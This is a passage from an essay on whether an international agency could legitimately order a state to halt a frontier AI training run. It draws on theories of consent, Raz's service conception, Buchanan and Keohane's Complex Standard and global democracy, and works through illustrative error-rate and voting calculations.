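The comparison with a legislature is weaker than it looks, because citizens who lose a vote at home usually share a constitution, a press and another election with those who win. States share much less, and their populations differ enormously. Guzman himself describes world democracy as utopian for the foreseeable future. He proposes that international organisations issue more recommendations and guidelines without waiting for unanimity, and that other states press reluctant ones to follow them. These rules would not be legally binding, so although Guzman is one of the sharpest critics of consent, his proposal falls well short of a halt order.

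He also concedes that international organisations will make mistakes, and that undoing them will normally take unanimous agreement. Here the bias towards the status quo works against the state that never agreed. If an agency banned Arcadia's run by majority vote but needed everyone's agreement to lift the ban, one rival could keep it in place forever. Anyone who weakens the consent requirement for making rules must also make those rules easier to repeal.

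International law contains some duties that states never expressly accepted. The book chapter *Significance of State Consent for the Legitimate Authority of Customary International Law* gives as examples the immunity of foreign heads of state and the prohibitions on slavery, torture and genocide. Few people would excuse a government for practising slavery on the grounds that it had never signed a treaty against it, so express consent can't be necessary for every duty. But these rules are a poor model for a compute threshold, which depends on a disputed technical estimate in a way that the wrongness of slavery does not. Custom also takes shape too slowly and unpredictably to be used to set a number.

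### What replaces consent in practice

*The Decay of Consent* (Krisch, 2014) examined whether states had responded to the obstacle of consent by moving towards majority voting. It covered three areas where countries depend on one another: competition law, climate change and the financing of terrorism. It found that formal international law was still largely consensual, but that states were increasingly bypassing it through informal arrangements or, in the case of powerful countries, by acting alone. In competition law, for instance, an American court held in 1945 that the United States could apply its own rules to foreign companies whose agreements affected the American market, without a treaty or a vote by other governments.

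Three areas cannot establish a general law, and things may have changed since 2014, but Krisch's finding is a problem for both defenders and critics of consent. Insisting on consent does not necessarily keep weak states safe, because a strong state that fails to get a treaty may impose its own rules, and fairer institutions will not necessarily take over where consent weakens. Krisch has some sympathy with the moral argument against consent but calls it one-sided because it leaves out the question of who should decide what. Benvenisti and Downs are more pessimistic about treaties themselves. They think powerful states have learned to exploit a scattered collection of treaty regimes, so that consent often does little more than make submission look voluntary.

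That is a reason to improve the conditions under which states consent, but not much of a reason to drop the requirement, since a weak country whose refusal has little effect would hardly be better off if its consent were no longer required.

In *Law Beyond the State*, the legal philosopher Samantha Besson replies to Liam Murphy, who denies that consent is the basis of international law's authority. She offers a democratic argument for giving consent a smaller role, as an exception to that authority. If consent were the basis, an agency would have no authority over Arcadia until Arcadia agreed. If consent is an exception, the agency may have authority on other grounds, such as its results, but a democratic refusal can exempt the state that refuses.

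This fits the intuition that an elected parliament's refusal deserves more respect than a dictator's. It works less well when the danger crosses borders. Arcadian voters can accept a risk to themselves, but if the model might also harm people in other countries, those people have not consented to the risk. A rule that lets Arcadia go ahead unless it agrees to stop takes account of Arcadia's lack of consent but ignores theirs.

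### Consent to a procedure

One of several compromises between a veto on every decision and a permanent surrender of judgement is for states to agree in advance on how decisions will be made. Under Article 40 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The Montreal Protocol provides otherwise for chemicals it already covers. Its parties can speed up cuts in those chemicals by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest, and the result binds every party. Restricting a new chemical requires an amendment, which states have to ratify.

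An AI treaty could copy that division. Members could lower a compute threshold by a double majority, perhaps a majority of states with large AI industries and a majority of states without them. An entirely new power, such as restricting research, would need fresh ratification. Arcadia could then be outvoted on the threshold and still have consented to the procedure in a meaningful sense, because it knew what the vote could change.

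An opt-out preserves more of a state's freedom. Under the 1946 whaling convention, a government that objects to a new rule within a set period does not have to follow it, and Norway has used this right to hunt whales commercially despite a moratorium. The harm from one country's whaling is limited, but an opt-out from a ban on dangerous AI training runs would mostly attract the states that the ban was meant to stop.

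A third possibility is to make states renew their consent. Buchanan and Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, suggest that states might periodically reaffirm the treaties that create international institutions, though they do not work out the details. Renewal would prevent an agency from relying for decades on consent given only once. It would also give every member a regular opportunity to hold out for concessions, and if the treaty lapsed without unanimous renewal, a single government could end it.

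### How easy should it be to leave?

A right to withdraw is the simplest protection for a state that changes its mind. Article 56 of the Vienna Convention generally rules out withdrawal from a treaty that has no exit clause, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then the state has to give at least twelve months' notice.

The fullest treatment of exit from an AI treaty is Lennart Finke's workshop paper in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026). He imagines that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap training compute, that some less capable states have stayed outside, and that nobody can physically stop a member from breaking the cap. He compares ways of relaxing or ending the restrictions, and two of his criteria are in tension. Accuracy means the restrictions ease only when the danger has really fallen, while preservation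 of sovereignty means a member keeps a plausible way out if its own assessment changes.

| What eases or ends the limit | Accuracy | Preservation of sovereignty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing specified | Medium | Low |
| A fixed expiry date | Low | Medium |
| A member's withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium |
| Creation of a single global AI project | Medium | Low |

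The ratings are one researcher's judgement, but the reasoning is clear. A member can withdraw because it fears a rival or wants the profits, and neither makes AI safer. Progress in safety research is a much better guide to the danger, but someone has to decide when there has been enough. If a council of experts decides, governments that disagree with it lose control.

Finke ranks accuracy first and sovereignty second. He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation proposes the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. This gives consent a large role, because governments, not the organisation, have the last word. It also lets a company that expects the agreement to lapse spend the fifth year preparing an enormous run.

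Finke would let a member withdraw after extraordinary events on four months' notice, which is shorter than in most of the 86 agreements compared in an earlier study. He bases this period on a scenario in which an outsider obtains enough chips to rival the leading members and starts building a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so with a longer notice period, the outsider might overtake the members while they were still bound by the agreement. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

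In Finke's scenario, then, the exit clause protects members against being overtaken. It does little to protect anyone against the member that leaves.

### Leaving on the eve of a forbidden run

Governments have previously changed their commitments at the last moment. In 1994 Canada passed a law that let it board Spanish and Portuguese fishing boats in international waters. Two days earlier, as Guzman recounts, it had changed its acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction to exclude disputes over such measures. Spain sued, and in 1998 the court ruled that it could not hear the case.

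Suppose Arcadia belongs to a treaty with Finke's four-month clause and wants to finish a run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty still binds Arcadia during the notice period, so exceeding its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP then would be a breach. But if the treaty allowed approved runs below the limit, Arcadia's company could get approval for one just under 10²⁴, start it 29 days before the exit date, and save the partly trained model. After Arcadia left, the remaining computation would take six days, or about fourteen hours with 10,000 chips. The other members would have had four months to object, but almost no time between when Arcadia's duties ended and when the model was finished.

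Whether Arcadia may do this depends partly on its reasons. Finke's exit clause, like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, requires extraordinary events. A rival's secret training run might qualify, but the prospect of a profitable model would not. In practice the departing state decides first whether events qualify, and others may dispute its decision, as many governments still dispute North Korea's withdrawal in 2003.

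Arcadia could also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. Finke finds it hard to predict which changes would qualify, but he thinks one likely case is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. However, Article 62 generally excludes changes that the parties foresaw, and negotiators who had read Finke's paper would struggle to argue that they had not foreseen this one.

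If Arcadia's grounds for leaving are genuine and it completes its notice period, it has a strong reply to the charge of bad faith, because the other members accepted the exit clause too. That reply is much weaker if Arcadia stayed just long enough to benefit from their restraint. They held back their own companies on the understanding that Arcadia was doing the same, so leaving on a pretext would give Arcadia a head start over them because they had complied.

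The drafters could close some of these gaps. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons keeps a withdrawing state bound while it is in an armed conflict, and an AI treaty could similarly postpone an exit while inspectors investigated a suspected unapproved training run. It could also require a departing state to delete models saved from approved runs. But a country that expects to need the exit may then refuse to join or, if it is already a member, cheat instead of giving notice. If, as Finke assumes, members cannot physically stop one another, concern for its reputation would be the main restraint on such a country.

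## Can good results justify an international authority?

Arcadia might have good reason to follow an agency it never agreed to obey. If the agency recognises dangerous models more reliably than Arcadia's own experts, Arcadians may be safer when their government follows the agency's orders. Philosophers call this justification instrumental because it rests on what an authority achieves. The best-known version is Joseph Raz's service conception, which holds that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps its subjects act on the reasons they already have.

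### Raz's service conception

In *The Service Conception*, Kirby (2017) finds three clear conditions in Raz's writings. The normal justification thesis requires that Arcadia conform better to the reasons that already apply to it by trying to follow the agency's orders than by not trying. Raz treats these reasons as facts rather than wishes, so a government can be wrong about them, and they include duties to other people. A government that would profit from a dangerous run may therefore have a decisive reason to stop it.

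Under the dependence thesis, an authority must reach its decisions by weighing the reasons that already apply to its subjects. An agency would meet this requirement if it stopped Arcadia's run because the model threatened people in Arcadia and elsewhere, but not if it stopped the run to protect an American company's market share, even if the model were dangerous.

The independence condition limits authority to matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. A well-designed computer program might choose a better husband for someone than she would, but she still has good reason to choose for herself. A state may likewise have good reason to choose its own official language, even if an international body might choose better.

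Consent has only a small part in this theory. On Kirby's reading, it can help justify an authority that nearly passes the other tests, but not one that clearly fails them.

An agency could therefore have authority over one state but not another. If American assessors were better than the agency's, the United States would learn nothing from deferring to it. Such unequal authority fits badly with the legal equality of states. But an agency can be useful even if its assessors know no more than a state's. Suppose the United States and China would each stop a risky run if the other did. An agency could set one limit and check both countries, which could help them do what each already has reason to do.

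### A hundred training runs

Suppose Arcadia's assessors and an international agency each examine the same 100 training runs, with these invented results:

| | Dangerous runs missed | Harmless runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Arcadia's assessors | 4 | 5 |
| Agency | 1 | 10 |

The agency makes eleven mistakes and Arcadia's assessors make nine, but the mistakes differ in kind. Let *M* be the average cost of missing a dangerous run and *F* the average cost of stopping a harmless one. Relying on the assessors costs 4*M* + 5*F*, and relying on the agency costs *M* + 10*F*. Arcadia does better with the agency if

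*M* + 10*F* < 4*M* + 5*F*, which simplifies to *M* > (5/3)*F*

If stopping a harmless run costs 300 million dollars, the agency's mistakes and the assessors' mistakes cost the same in total when each missed run costs 500 million. At 600 million per missed run, the agency's mistakes cost 3.6 billion dollars and the assessors' cost 3.9 billion. At 400 million, the assessors' mistakes cost less, at 3.1 billion against 3.4 billion for the agency's.

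If Arcadia's ministers tried to improve on both by obeying only the halt orders that their own assessors agree with, a run would stop only if both bodies thought it dangerous. The four dangerous runs that the assessors miss would then all go ahead. Raz thinks an order should replace the subject's own judgement because reconsidering every order on its merits brings back the mistakes that the subject was deferring to avoid.

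There is an exception if Arcadia can reliably recognise a particular kind of mistake. If the agency keeps confusing harmless weather models with dangerous ones, and Arcadia's assessors never do, Arcadia should decide about weather models itself and defer on other models. Føllesdal (2017), in *The Legitimate Authority of International Courts and Its Limits*, argues that substantive content may justify states in disobeying international courts. The service conception can accommodate some such disobedience, but only if a state is more reliable at identifying which decisions to reject than the court is at avoiding the errors.

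### When the subject is a state

The philosopher John Tasioulas applied the service conception to international law in 2010. On this view, international law binds a state if the state would conform better to its reasons by following the law than by relying on its own judgement. One objection is that self-determination might matter to states as personal freedom matters to individuals, in which case the independence condition would exempt them. Tasioulas answers that a community's self-determination has value only to the extent that it serves its members' interests.

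Sovereignty still has value, because people benefit from living in a community that outsiders may not coerce. The rules that protect such communities have to bind every state. Tasioulas also accepts that some matters should be left to states' free choice. He suggests state consent and democratic procedures as ways to protect that freedom, but on this account the agency's authority does not come from consent.

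But an agency gives its orders to governments, while the people who gain or lose may live anywhere. Suppose that stopping a harmless run costs 300 million dollars, all of it in Arcadia, and that missing a dangerous run costs 300 million in Arcadia and 2.7 billion abroad. For Arcadians alone, a miss costs the same as a false halt. That ratio of 1 is below the threshold of 5/3, so they do better with their own assessors. For everyone together, a miss costs ten times as much as a false halt, so Arcadia should defer to the agency, even though the agency's record is the same in both calculations.

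Antoinette Scherz's *You Can't Tell Me What to Do!* (2022) gives a reason to count the foreign losses. She thinks people have a right to decide matters that affect only themselves, and that states have a similar right over a much smaller range of matters. Few of a government's choices are purely its own business, because it acts for its citizens and its decisions often affect foreigners. Allowing a training run that might harm people abroad is clearly not such a choice. Governments can still disagree about how much a foreigner's loss should count compared with a citizen's.

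### The complex standard

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane also begin with benefits but do not think benefits are enough. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, they propose a test called the Complex Standard, which combines the consent of democratic states with three substantive criteria and requirements about information.

Buchanan and Keohane mean something weaker by legitimacy than Raz does. In their view, a legitimate institution is justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and people have moral reasons to comply or at least not to interfere. They think a duty on everyone to obey every rule is too strong a requirement for global institutions, which generally do not wield coercive power. An AI agency that could disable chips would have such power, so passing their test might not be enough to justify everything it did.

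They also do not require an institution to be fully just. People disagree about what justice requires, and if everyone withheld support until an institution met their own standard, few institutions could function. Progress towards justice also depends on working institutions.

Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate unless democratic states that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it. Imposing rules on a democratic people without its consent seems to violate its self-determination. They give no such weight to the consent of tyrannies, which they think have no legitimacy to pass on. But a democracy waging an unjust war cannot make an institution illegitimate by objecting when the institution tries to stop the war. Nor does every democracy have to join, and Switzerland's absence from the United Nations until 2002 did not make the UN illegitimate.

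This consent is not sufficient either. Weak democracies may have no practical alternative to joining, officials make many decisions that voters never see, and democratic governments tend to neglect people in other countries.

**Minimal moral acceptability** requires that an institution not persist in serious injustice, which Buchanan and Keohane understand mainly as violating the least controversial human rights: physical security, liberty and subsistence. They do not require every institution to promote human rights actively, since being able to help does not show that an institution has a duty to.

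**Comparative benefit** requires the institution to provide benefits that states could not obtain without it. Its legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would do much better and switching to it would not cause excessive expense or disruption. An AI agency would therefore have to do better than both no regulation and national regulators working together.

**Institutional integrity.** The institution's actions must not differ egregiously from its own procedures and stated goals. Buchanan and Keohane's main example is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to pay for food. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies, and more than half of the companies in the programme paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's regime. The most serious charge was that neither the Security Council's oversight bodies nor the Secretary-General's office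 followed the UN's accountability procedures. An AI agency would fail this test if it routinely excused a powerful member's training runs while stopping similar ones in Arcadia.

An institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of these three criteria it meets and the more fully it meets them. In extraordinary circumstances it might fail one and still be legitimate, for instance if it protected basic rights and every available alternative was worse. This exception is reasonable, but an AI agency could easily abuse it, because officials who believe the alternative to their agency is human extinction will find almost any failing tolerable.

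Outsiders usually cannot see enough to judge whether an institution meets the substantive criteria. Buchanan and Keohane therefore require it to produce reliable information, explain its controversial decisions publicly, and let outsiders challenge both its goals and how it is held accountable. If it persistently withholds the information critics need, they may presume that it is illegitimate. Buchanan and Keohane compare these critics to a used-car buyer, who has good reason to suspect a fault if the seller won't let a mechanic look under the bonnet.

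The standard deals with disagreement about justice in the same way. Buchanan and Keohane ask for agreement on a few basic rights now and a process for arguing for more demanding standards later. They do not try to settle what a just world order would look like.

An AI agency would find the information requirement unusually hard to meet. To explain publicly why Arcadia's model is dangerous, it might have to reveal how to build a similar one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would also ban publication of some AI research, which could leave outside experts without the information they need to check the agency's judgements. The agency could show its evidence to independent reviewers who promised to keep it secret. This would be better than nothing, but the public would have to trust the reviewers.

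### Who gets the benefit?

In the conference paper *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, Karlsson Schaffer (2010) criticises Buchanan and Keohane for treating institutions as tools for increasing general welfare. Powerful states shape institutions to suit themselves, and an institution that benefits one group may harm another. His example is a body that prevents irregular migration. It might help governments in both rich and poor countries while making would-be migrants worse off. Whether such a body is beneficial depends on whose welfare counts, which Buchanan and Keohane's standard does not specify.

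He finds the same gap in their main argument, which holds that individuals have a reason not to interfere with institutions because those institutions benefit states. An Arcadian engineer who loses her job when the agency stops a harmless run may reasonably ask why a benefit to her government should matter to her. The argument must also show that the benefit reaches individuals or that she has a duty to accept the loss for other people's sake.

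More broadly, Karlsson Schaffer argues that Buchanan and Keohane present political conflict as a lack of knowledge. They say that institutions should meet higher human rights standards as people come to understand those rights more clearly. He replies that people often understand one another and still disagree. For example, more information won't reconcile a company that wants to sell its model with a neighbour who would rather nobody built it.

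Some of this criticism is too harsh. Buchanan and Keohane distinguish moral disagreement from uncertainty, and they discuss the complaint that rich countries unfairly dominate institutions. Their information requirement also lets outsiders challenge an institution's aims, which allows for political opposition as well as learning. But Karlsson Schaffer is right that argument has to end in a decision, and the standard leaves largely open who makes it.

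He also argues that their reasons for thinking democratic consent insufficient count against requiring it at all, because consent may be nearly worthless if weak states cannot refuse and voters have little influence. This does not follow, since a safeguard can be insufficient and still worth requiring, like a smoke alarm that sometimes fails. His practical questions are harder to answer, because the standard leaves open whether India's consent should count for more than Iceland's and what happens when democracies disagree.

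### Does better judgement give a right to command?

A skilled investor may know better than her neighbour which shares he should sell, but she has no right to order him to sell them. Himma's *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right* takes its title from this objection to the service conception. Applied to Arcadia, the objection is that an agency's better record shows only that its advice is worth taking.

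Raz could reply that the investor's neighbour has an interest in managing his own money, which the independence condition protects. Arcadia has a weaker claim to decide alone, because its mistakes could kill people in other countries. That is a good answer to the investor example, but it doesn't fully meet the objection. It doesn't explain why this particular agency would be entitled to decide, even if Arcadia isn't.

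Suppose two agencies, one in Geneva and one in Singapore, both have better records than Arcadia's assessors. One orders a halt to the run, while the other permits it. If their records are equally good, the service conception does not determine which one Arcadia should follow. Consent could settle the question, as could a fair procedure that appointed one of them.

Some critics say that the service conception overlooks a special bond between rulers and ruled that political authority needs. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considers whether consent or identification with a community might create such a bond. Few people identify with an international inspectorate, so if the bond is necessary, an AI agency would probably have to rely on consent.

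Buchanan and Keohane instead reply that some benefits exist only if states treat an institution's rules as binding, because coordination fails when each state decides for itself which rules to follow. They conclude that an institution has a right to rule if it provides such benefits and also meets their moral and informational requirements. This is convincing for an established agency that most states already obey, since a state that defied it could ruin valuable cooperation, but less so for a new agency, whose authority cannot rest on cooperation that has not begun.

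### Authority and autonomy

Scherz proposes an autonomy-based alternative, which judges an institution by the risks and benefits it creates for people's equal personal and political autonomy. Personal autonomy is freedom to make one's own choices without being subject to someone else's. Political autonomy is equal standing in making the laws one lives under. An agency could improve every decision about training runs and still fail this test if the people affected had no part in making its rules.

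Scherz starts by arguing that if legitimacy depended on objective facts about what states ought to do, people who disagreed about those facts could not agree on which institutions to obey. She cites the philosopher Fabienne Peter, who argues that many political questions are so complex that nobody has a sufficiently justified belief about the right answer. Peter would let people's wills decide only in those cases. Scherz gives autonomy a larger role, because thinking that a view is correct does not by itself entitle someone to impose it.

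Peter objects that if legitimacy depends entirely on what people want, arbitrary decisions could be legitimate, even terrible ones. One answer is that a decision to support slavery or genocide denies its victims the equal standing that the theory requires. This answer covers the worst cases, but most disputes about AI are less clear. People can recognise one another as equals and still disagree about whether to allow a model that may cure diseases but may also be dangerous.

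On the autonomy-based view, Arcadia may not simply refuse to cooperate. Scherz concludes that all states have reasons to join and comply with arrangements that protect the equal autonomy of their own citizens and of other peoples. A catastrophe would destroy the autonomy of everyone it killed, so preventing one would count strongly in an agency's favour. But an agency controlled by two governments would leave most of the world's people with no share in its decisions. Both considerations matter on this view, but it does not specify how much loss of control a given gain in safety would justify.

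Arthur Applbaum offers another theory based on freedom in his 2019 book on legitimacy. In his view, people remain free under an authority only if they belong to a group that is itself a free agent, able to deliberate, choose and act. This may explain a citizen's relation to a well-functioning state, but humanity is not organised into such a group. Applbaum also thinks intervention can sometimes be justified to free a people whose regime does not represent them. The autonomy-based view is more cautious and gives some protection to states that are not fully democratic, because colonial powers also claimed to be freeing the people they ruled.

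### When the error rates are in dispute

The calculation for Arcadia assumed that everyone knew how often each body was wrong. Suppose they agree that Arcadia's assessors miss four dangerous runs and wrongly stop five, but disagree about the agency:

| Estimate of the agency's errors in 100 runs | Arcadia does better by deferring if |
|---|---|
| Misses 1, wrongly stops 10 | A miss costs more than 1.7 false halts |
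| Misses 3, wrongly stops 10 | A miss costs more than 5 false halts |
| Misses 1, wrongly stops 40 | A miss costs more than 11.7 false halts |
| Misses 4, wrongly stops 10 | Never |

If missing a dangerous run could kill millions of people, Arcadia should defer to the agency on any of the first three estimates. This is the best argument for accepting an agency that orders many unnecessary halts. But on the last estimate, the agency misses as many dangerous runs as Arcadia does, so deferring only adds unnecessary halts, however terrible a miss would be. Advocates of the agency therefore have to show not only that a miss would be catastrophic but also that the agency would miss fewer dangerous runs than Arcadia. It might miss more if its rules drove developers to hidden sites.

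Experience would be slow to settle this. If runs are independent, an assessor who misses 4 per cent of the time has a 44 per cent chance of getting through 20 runs without a miss, and one who misses 1 per cent of the time has an 82 per cent chance. A clean record over 20 runs is therefore weak evidence that an assessor is the more accurate of the two. False halts are even harder to count, because nobody can observe whether an unfinished model would have been harmless.

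People also disagree about what counts as an error. Suppose assessors approve a training run that has a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction, and nothing bad happens. Someone who looks only at outcomes would say the assessors were right. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who consider that risk unacceptable, would say the assessors made a terrible decision and were lucky. More data about outcomes would not resolve this disagreement.

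Raz wrote that an authority must be knowable to its subjects, because people cannot reliably benefit from obeying an authority they cannot reliably identify. Kirby argues that Raz's work is inconsistent about whether subjects must actually believe that the authority meets the conditions. If they must, a better agency has no authority over Arcadia until Arcadia can reliably recognise that it is better. If not, the agency may already have authority that Arcadia's ministers cannot detect. Either way, the ministers cannot use the service conception to decide what to do while they cannot find out whose record is better.

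Neither Arcadia nor the agency should settle the question alone, because each would be judging itself. An independent panel could secretly build dangerous abilities into some of a set of AI models, give the whole set to both sides' assessors, and count each side's mistakes. Both sides could help choose the panel, and it could publish its methods as far as security allowed. This would be fairer than trusting either side's account of its own record. But it would test only for dangers the panel had thought of, and much of the worry about AI concerns dangers nobody has anticipated.

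The panel also could not decide how many harmless runs are worth stopping to prevent one disaster. That depends on how people value medical progress, profit and safety, and on who bears each loss. Experts have no special claim to make that judgment, so the people affected need some say, through their governments or more directly.

The panel may have to decide before any of this is finished, and letting Arcadia continue is also a decision. If the panel ordered a short pause that expired unless renewed, a mistaken halt would do less harm. On the same evidence, such a pause would be easier to justify than a permanent ban, provided that waiting did not destroy most of the project's value.

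The instrumental case is much stronger for measurement than for judgements of danger. Inspectors can show others how they concluded that a training run had passed 10²⁴ FLOP, so an agency could build a record on such measurements that even a suspicious government could check. If the agency did better than national inspectors, Arcadia would have good reason to accept its count, though not yet its view of whether the model was too dangerous to finish.

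## Must an international authority be democratic?

Arcadia and an AI agency could agree on every fact about a training run and still disagree about whether to stop it. Democracies settle such disagreements by voting. The world has no common electorate, and political theorists are divided over whether an international body needs one, or some substitute, before it may give binding orders.

### Can an international body be democratic at all?

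The American political scientist Robert Dahl thought an international authority need not be democratic. In *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999), he concluded that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". Citizens have great difficulty controlling foreign policy even in democratic countries, and Dahl saw no reason to expect them to control an organisation that also answers to many other countries. A real public debate would need an international equivalent of parties and candidates competing for office.

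Dahl described international organisations as systems of bargaining between bureaucracies. He did not want states to abandon them, since they might do enough good to be worth having. But he saw no reason to call them democratic just to make them seem more legitimate, and he wanted governments to count the loss of popular control as a drawback. On this view, an international AI agency would have to justify its orders by something other than democracy, such as its results.

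Moravcsik (2004), in *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?*, objects that critics measure international bodies against an ideal that no country meets. Voters have little time for politics and often know little about it, so they let others decide. They leave the approval of medicines to experts, and they let judges protect minorities from majorities. They also sometimes give governments discretion in trade talks, because industries that want protection would otherwise defeat the larger but less organised public. If an international body does about as well as the national systems it partly replaces, Moravcsik would give it the benefit of the doubt.

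Moravcsik's test case was the European Union, which most commentators considered undemocratic. In 2004 the EU had no police or army, and its revenue could not exceed about 1.3 per cent of its members' economic output. Ordinary laws needed between 70 and 100 per cent of the weighted votes in the Council of Ministers, where elected governments could recall their representatives or give them new instructions at any time. EU officials had the most independence in fields such as central banking, where many democracies also limit politicians' influence. Moravcsik conceded that the European Central Bank was more independent than any national central bank that he knew of.

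An AI agency that only counted FLOP would fit this defence fairly well, since few voters want to supervise such measurements themselves. A power to order halts would fit it less well. Moravcsik described an EU that used almost no coercion and mostly handled matters that voters cared little about, whereas stopping a country's most valuable AI project would be coercive and voters would care about it.

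Moravcsik doubted that his favourable verdict would hold elsewhere, because he had assumed that the member states were influential, democratic and technically competent. Governments' technical competence is a problem when the subject is AI. A former official of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, points out in IPS Journal that only a few governments have an AI ministry, and that none of those ministries can investigate or punish companies. Arcadia's ministers might have the authority to instruct their delegate to the agency without knowing what to tell her.

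### Fair agreement or a global parliament?

The philosopher Tom Christiano would base legitimacy on agreements between states that represent their peoples, a model he calls a fair democratic association. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (Lefkowitz 2016) examines this model. The states negotiate under free and fair conditions, and the rules they agree on bind them. Treaty law requires much less, so the general who seized power in Arcadia could bind the country legally. On Christiano's model, his signature would give an agreement no democratic legitimacy, because he represented nobody.

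Christiano prefers this to a world parliament partly because citizens of the same country have far more at stake together than they do with foreigners. Equal votes in a world parliament would often give people with little at stake as much say as people with a great deal. A group that kept losing votes there also could not opt out, whereas a state can refuse to sign a treaty. Christiano also worries that few people would follow the politics of a body so far from their lives, a problem he thinks is less severe when national governments negotiate.

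Lefkowitz doubts that last point. Negotiators may present only the views of their country's majority, while a global body could give national minorities a second chance to be heard. He also thinks citizens may know so little about treaties that negotiation between elected governments barely improves matters.

A more practical problem for the model is that China has no competitive national elections. An AI treaty with China would therefore fail Christiano's test, while a treaty without China would leave one of the two leading AI powers free to continue. Christiano thinks that reforms like Buchanan and Keohane's Complex Standard might give states reasons to go along with an undemocratic body's decisions, but not a duty to obey the decisions they disagree with. Lefkowitz answers that Christiano asks for too much. National politicians know little about foreigners and have strong incentives to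 favour their own voters, so an imperfect international body might still treat everyone more justly than they would. This is a version of Raz's argument from results, and it applies only if the agency is less biased than the governments it commands.

David Held and Daniele Archibugi, who developed the theory of cosmopolitan democracy in the 1990s, proposed an elected assembly alongside the UN's existing one, international courts whose jurisdiction states could not refuse, and cross-border referendums. States would survive, but people would also vote as citizens of the world. *La democracia cosmopolita* (2004) lists among the theory's premises that democracy at home favours peace but does not necessarily produce a virtuous foreign policy. If so, making every government democratic would not be enough, because voters in one country could still choose to endanger people in another.

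In the same list, democracy is a process rather than a fixed set of procedures, which allows a partial answer to Dahl. A world assembly could start weak and gain powers later, as the European Parliament did. Moravcsik describes how that parliament gradually took over much of the Commission's power to shape EU laws. But he also describes its elections as apathetic, with fairly few people choosing between national parties on national issues. That result, after decades of integration among neighbouring democracies, offers only modest encouragement for a world parliament.

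### Who is affected?

Many arguments for global democracy start from the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The principle gives borders no special importance. If Arcadia's model could harm people in a neighbouring country, those people have a claim to take part in the decision even though they are not Arcadian citizens.

The principle is hard to apply because someone has to decide who is affected. Arcadia's decision mainly matters to the company, its customers and its competitors if the model is harmless, but to everybody if it is dangerous. So nobody can draw up the list of voters without first deciding whether the model is dangerous, which is the question they would be voting on. The political theorist Robert Goodin avoided this problem by including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. But that would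 give nearly everyone on earth a vote on nearly everything, probably including Arcadia's tax policy.

People also disagree about whether everyone on the list should have an equal say. Lefkowitz discusses Laura Valentini's view that influence should be proportional to what a person has at stake. Her example is that Bangladeshis have more at stake in climate policy than people in Britain. Lefkowitz replies that the two groups may want different limits on warming but have, in the long term, a roughly equal interest in how the world sets the limit. An equal interest seems doubtful in Bangladesh's case, because the sea threatens so much of its land. It is more plausible when the danger is human extinction, since everyone alive would die. If the main dangers of AI were unemployment or lost profits, the stakes would again be unequal.

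Lefkowitz has a deeper objection to deriving global democracy from affected interests. He argues that if two countries can treat each other justly simply by limiting what they do to each other, they have no duty to live under common laws, even if both would gain from them. A country that declines a trade agreement may leave its neighbours poorer than they could have been, but it does not wrong them by declining. This position is the converse of Immanuel Kant's argument that people who cannot avoid interacting must submit to a common legal order. Lefkowitz thinks the rules that states must accept today are mostly those that keep them from harming one another, such as the ban on aggressive war and rules on responsibility for cross-border pollution.

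This is a good argument against a world parliament with general powers. Whether it helps Arcadia depends on how far the harm from its model could spread. If Arcadia could keep any damage inside its own borders, its neighbours could not demand a vote on the run merely because they would like to influence it. If a failure could kill people everywhere, Arcadia could avoid endangering them only by not training the model. The run would then resemble climate policy, which Lefkowitz counts among the very few matters in which all people may have a significant and roughly equal stake. Even then, his argument would show only that Arcadia must accept common rules, not whether an elected parliament or a council of governments should write them.

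### Counting states and counting people

The UN has 193 members, so 97 of them form a majority. By the UN's estimates for 2024, the 97 least populous members together had about 280 million people, or 3.4 per cent of humanity. If each state had one vote, they could outvote the other 96.6 per cent. On important questions the General Assembly requires two-thirds of the members voting, which is 129 if everyone votes, but the 129 least populous members still had less than 9 per cent of the world's people.

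If votes were proportional to population, the same 97 small states would have about 3 percent of the vote. India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil could together outvote the other 186 members.

| Voting rule | Smallest winning coalition | Its share of humanity | Whom the rule treats as equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per state, simple majority | The 97 least populous states | 3.4% | States |
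| One vote per state, two-thirds majority | The 129 least populous states | 8.7% | States |
| Votes in proportion to population | The 7 most populous states | 51% | People, if their governments speak for them |
| A majority of states that also represents a majority of people | 97 states, including enough large ones | More than 50% | Neither fully, but neither can be ignored |

One vote per state respects the equality of states in the UN Charter, but it gives a Tuvaluan a share of a vote roughly 150,000 times as large as an Indian's. Weighting votes by population counts people equally, but only nominally. If 51 per cent of Indians elected a government that opposed a halt, all of India's votes would count against the halt, including those of the Indians who wanted it. China's government would cast 17 per cent of the world's votes without having won an election. *A comment on Dahl's skepticism*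 (1999), by an economist, notes that members of international bodies often differ vastly in population and that usually not all of them are democracies.

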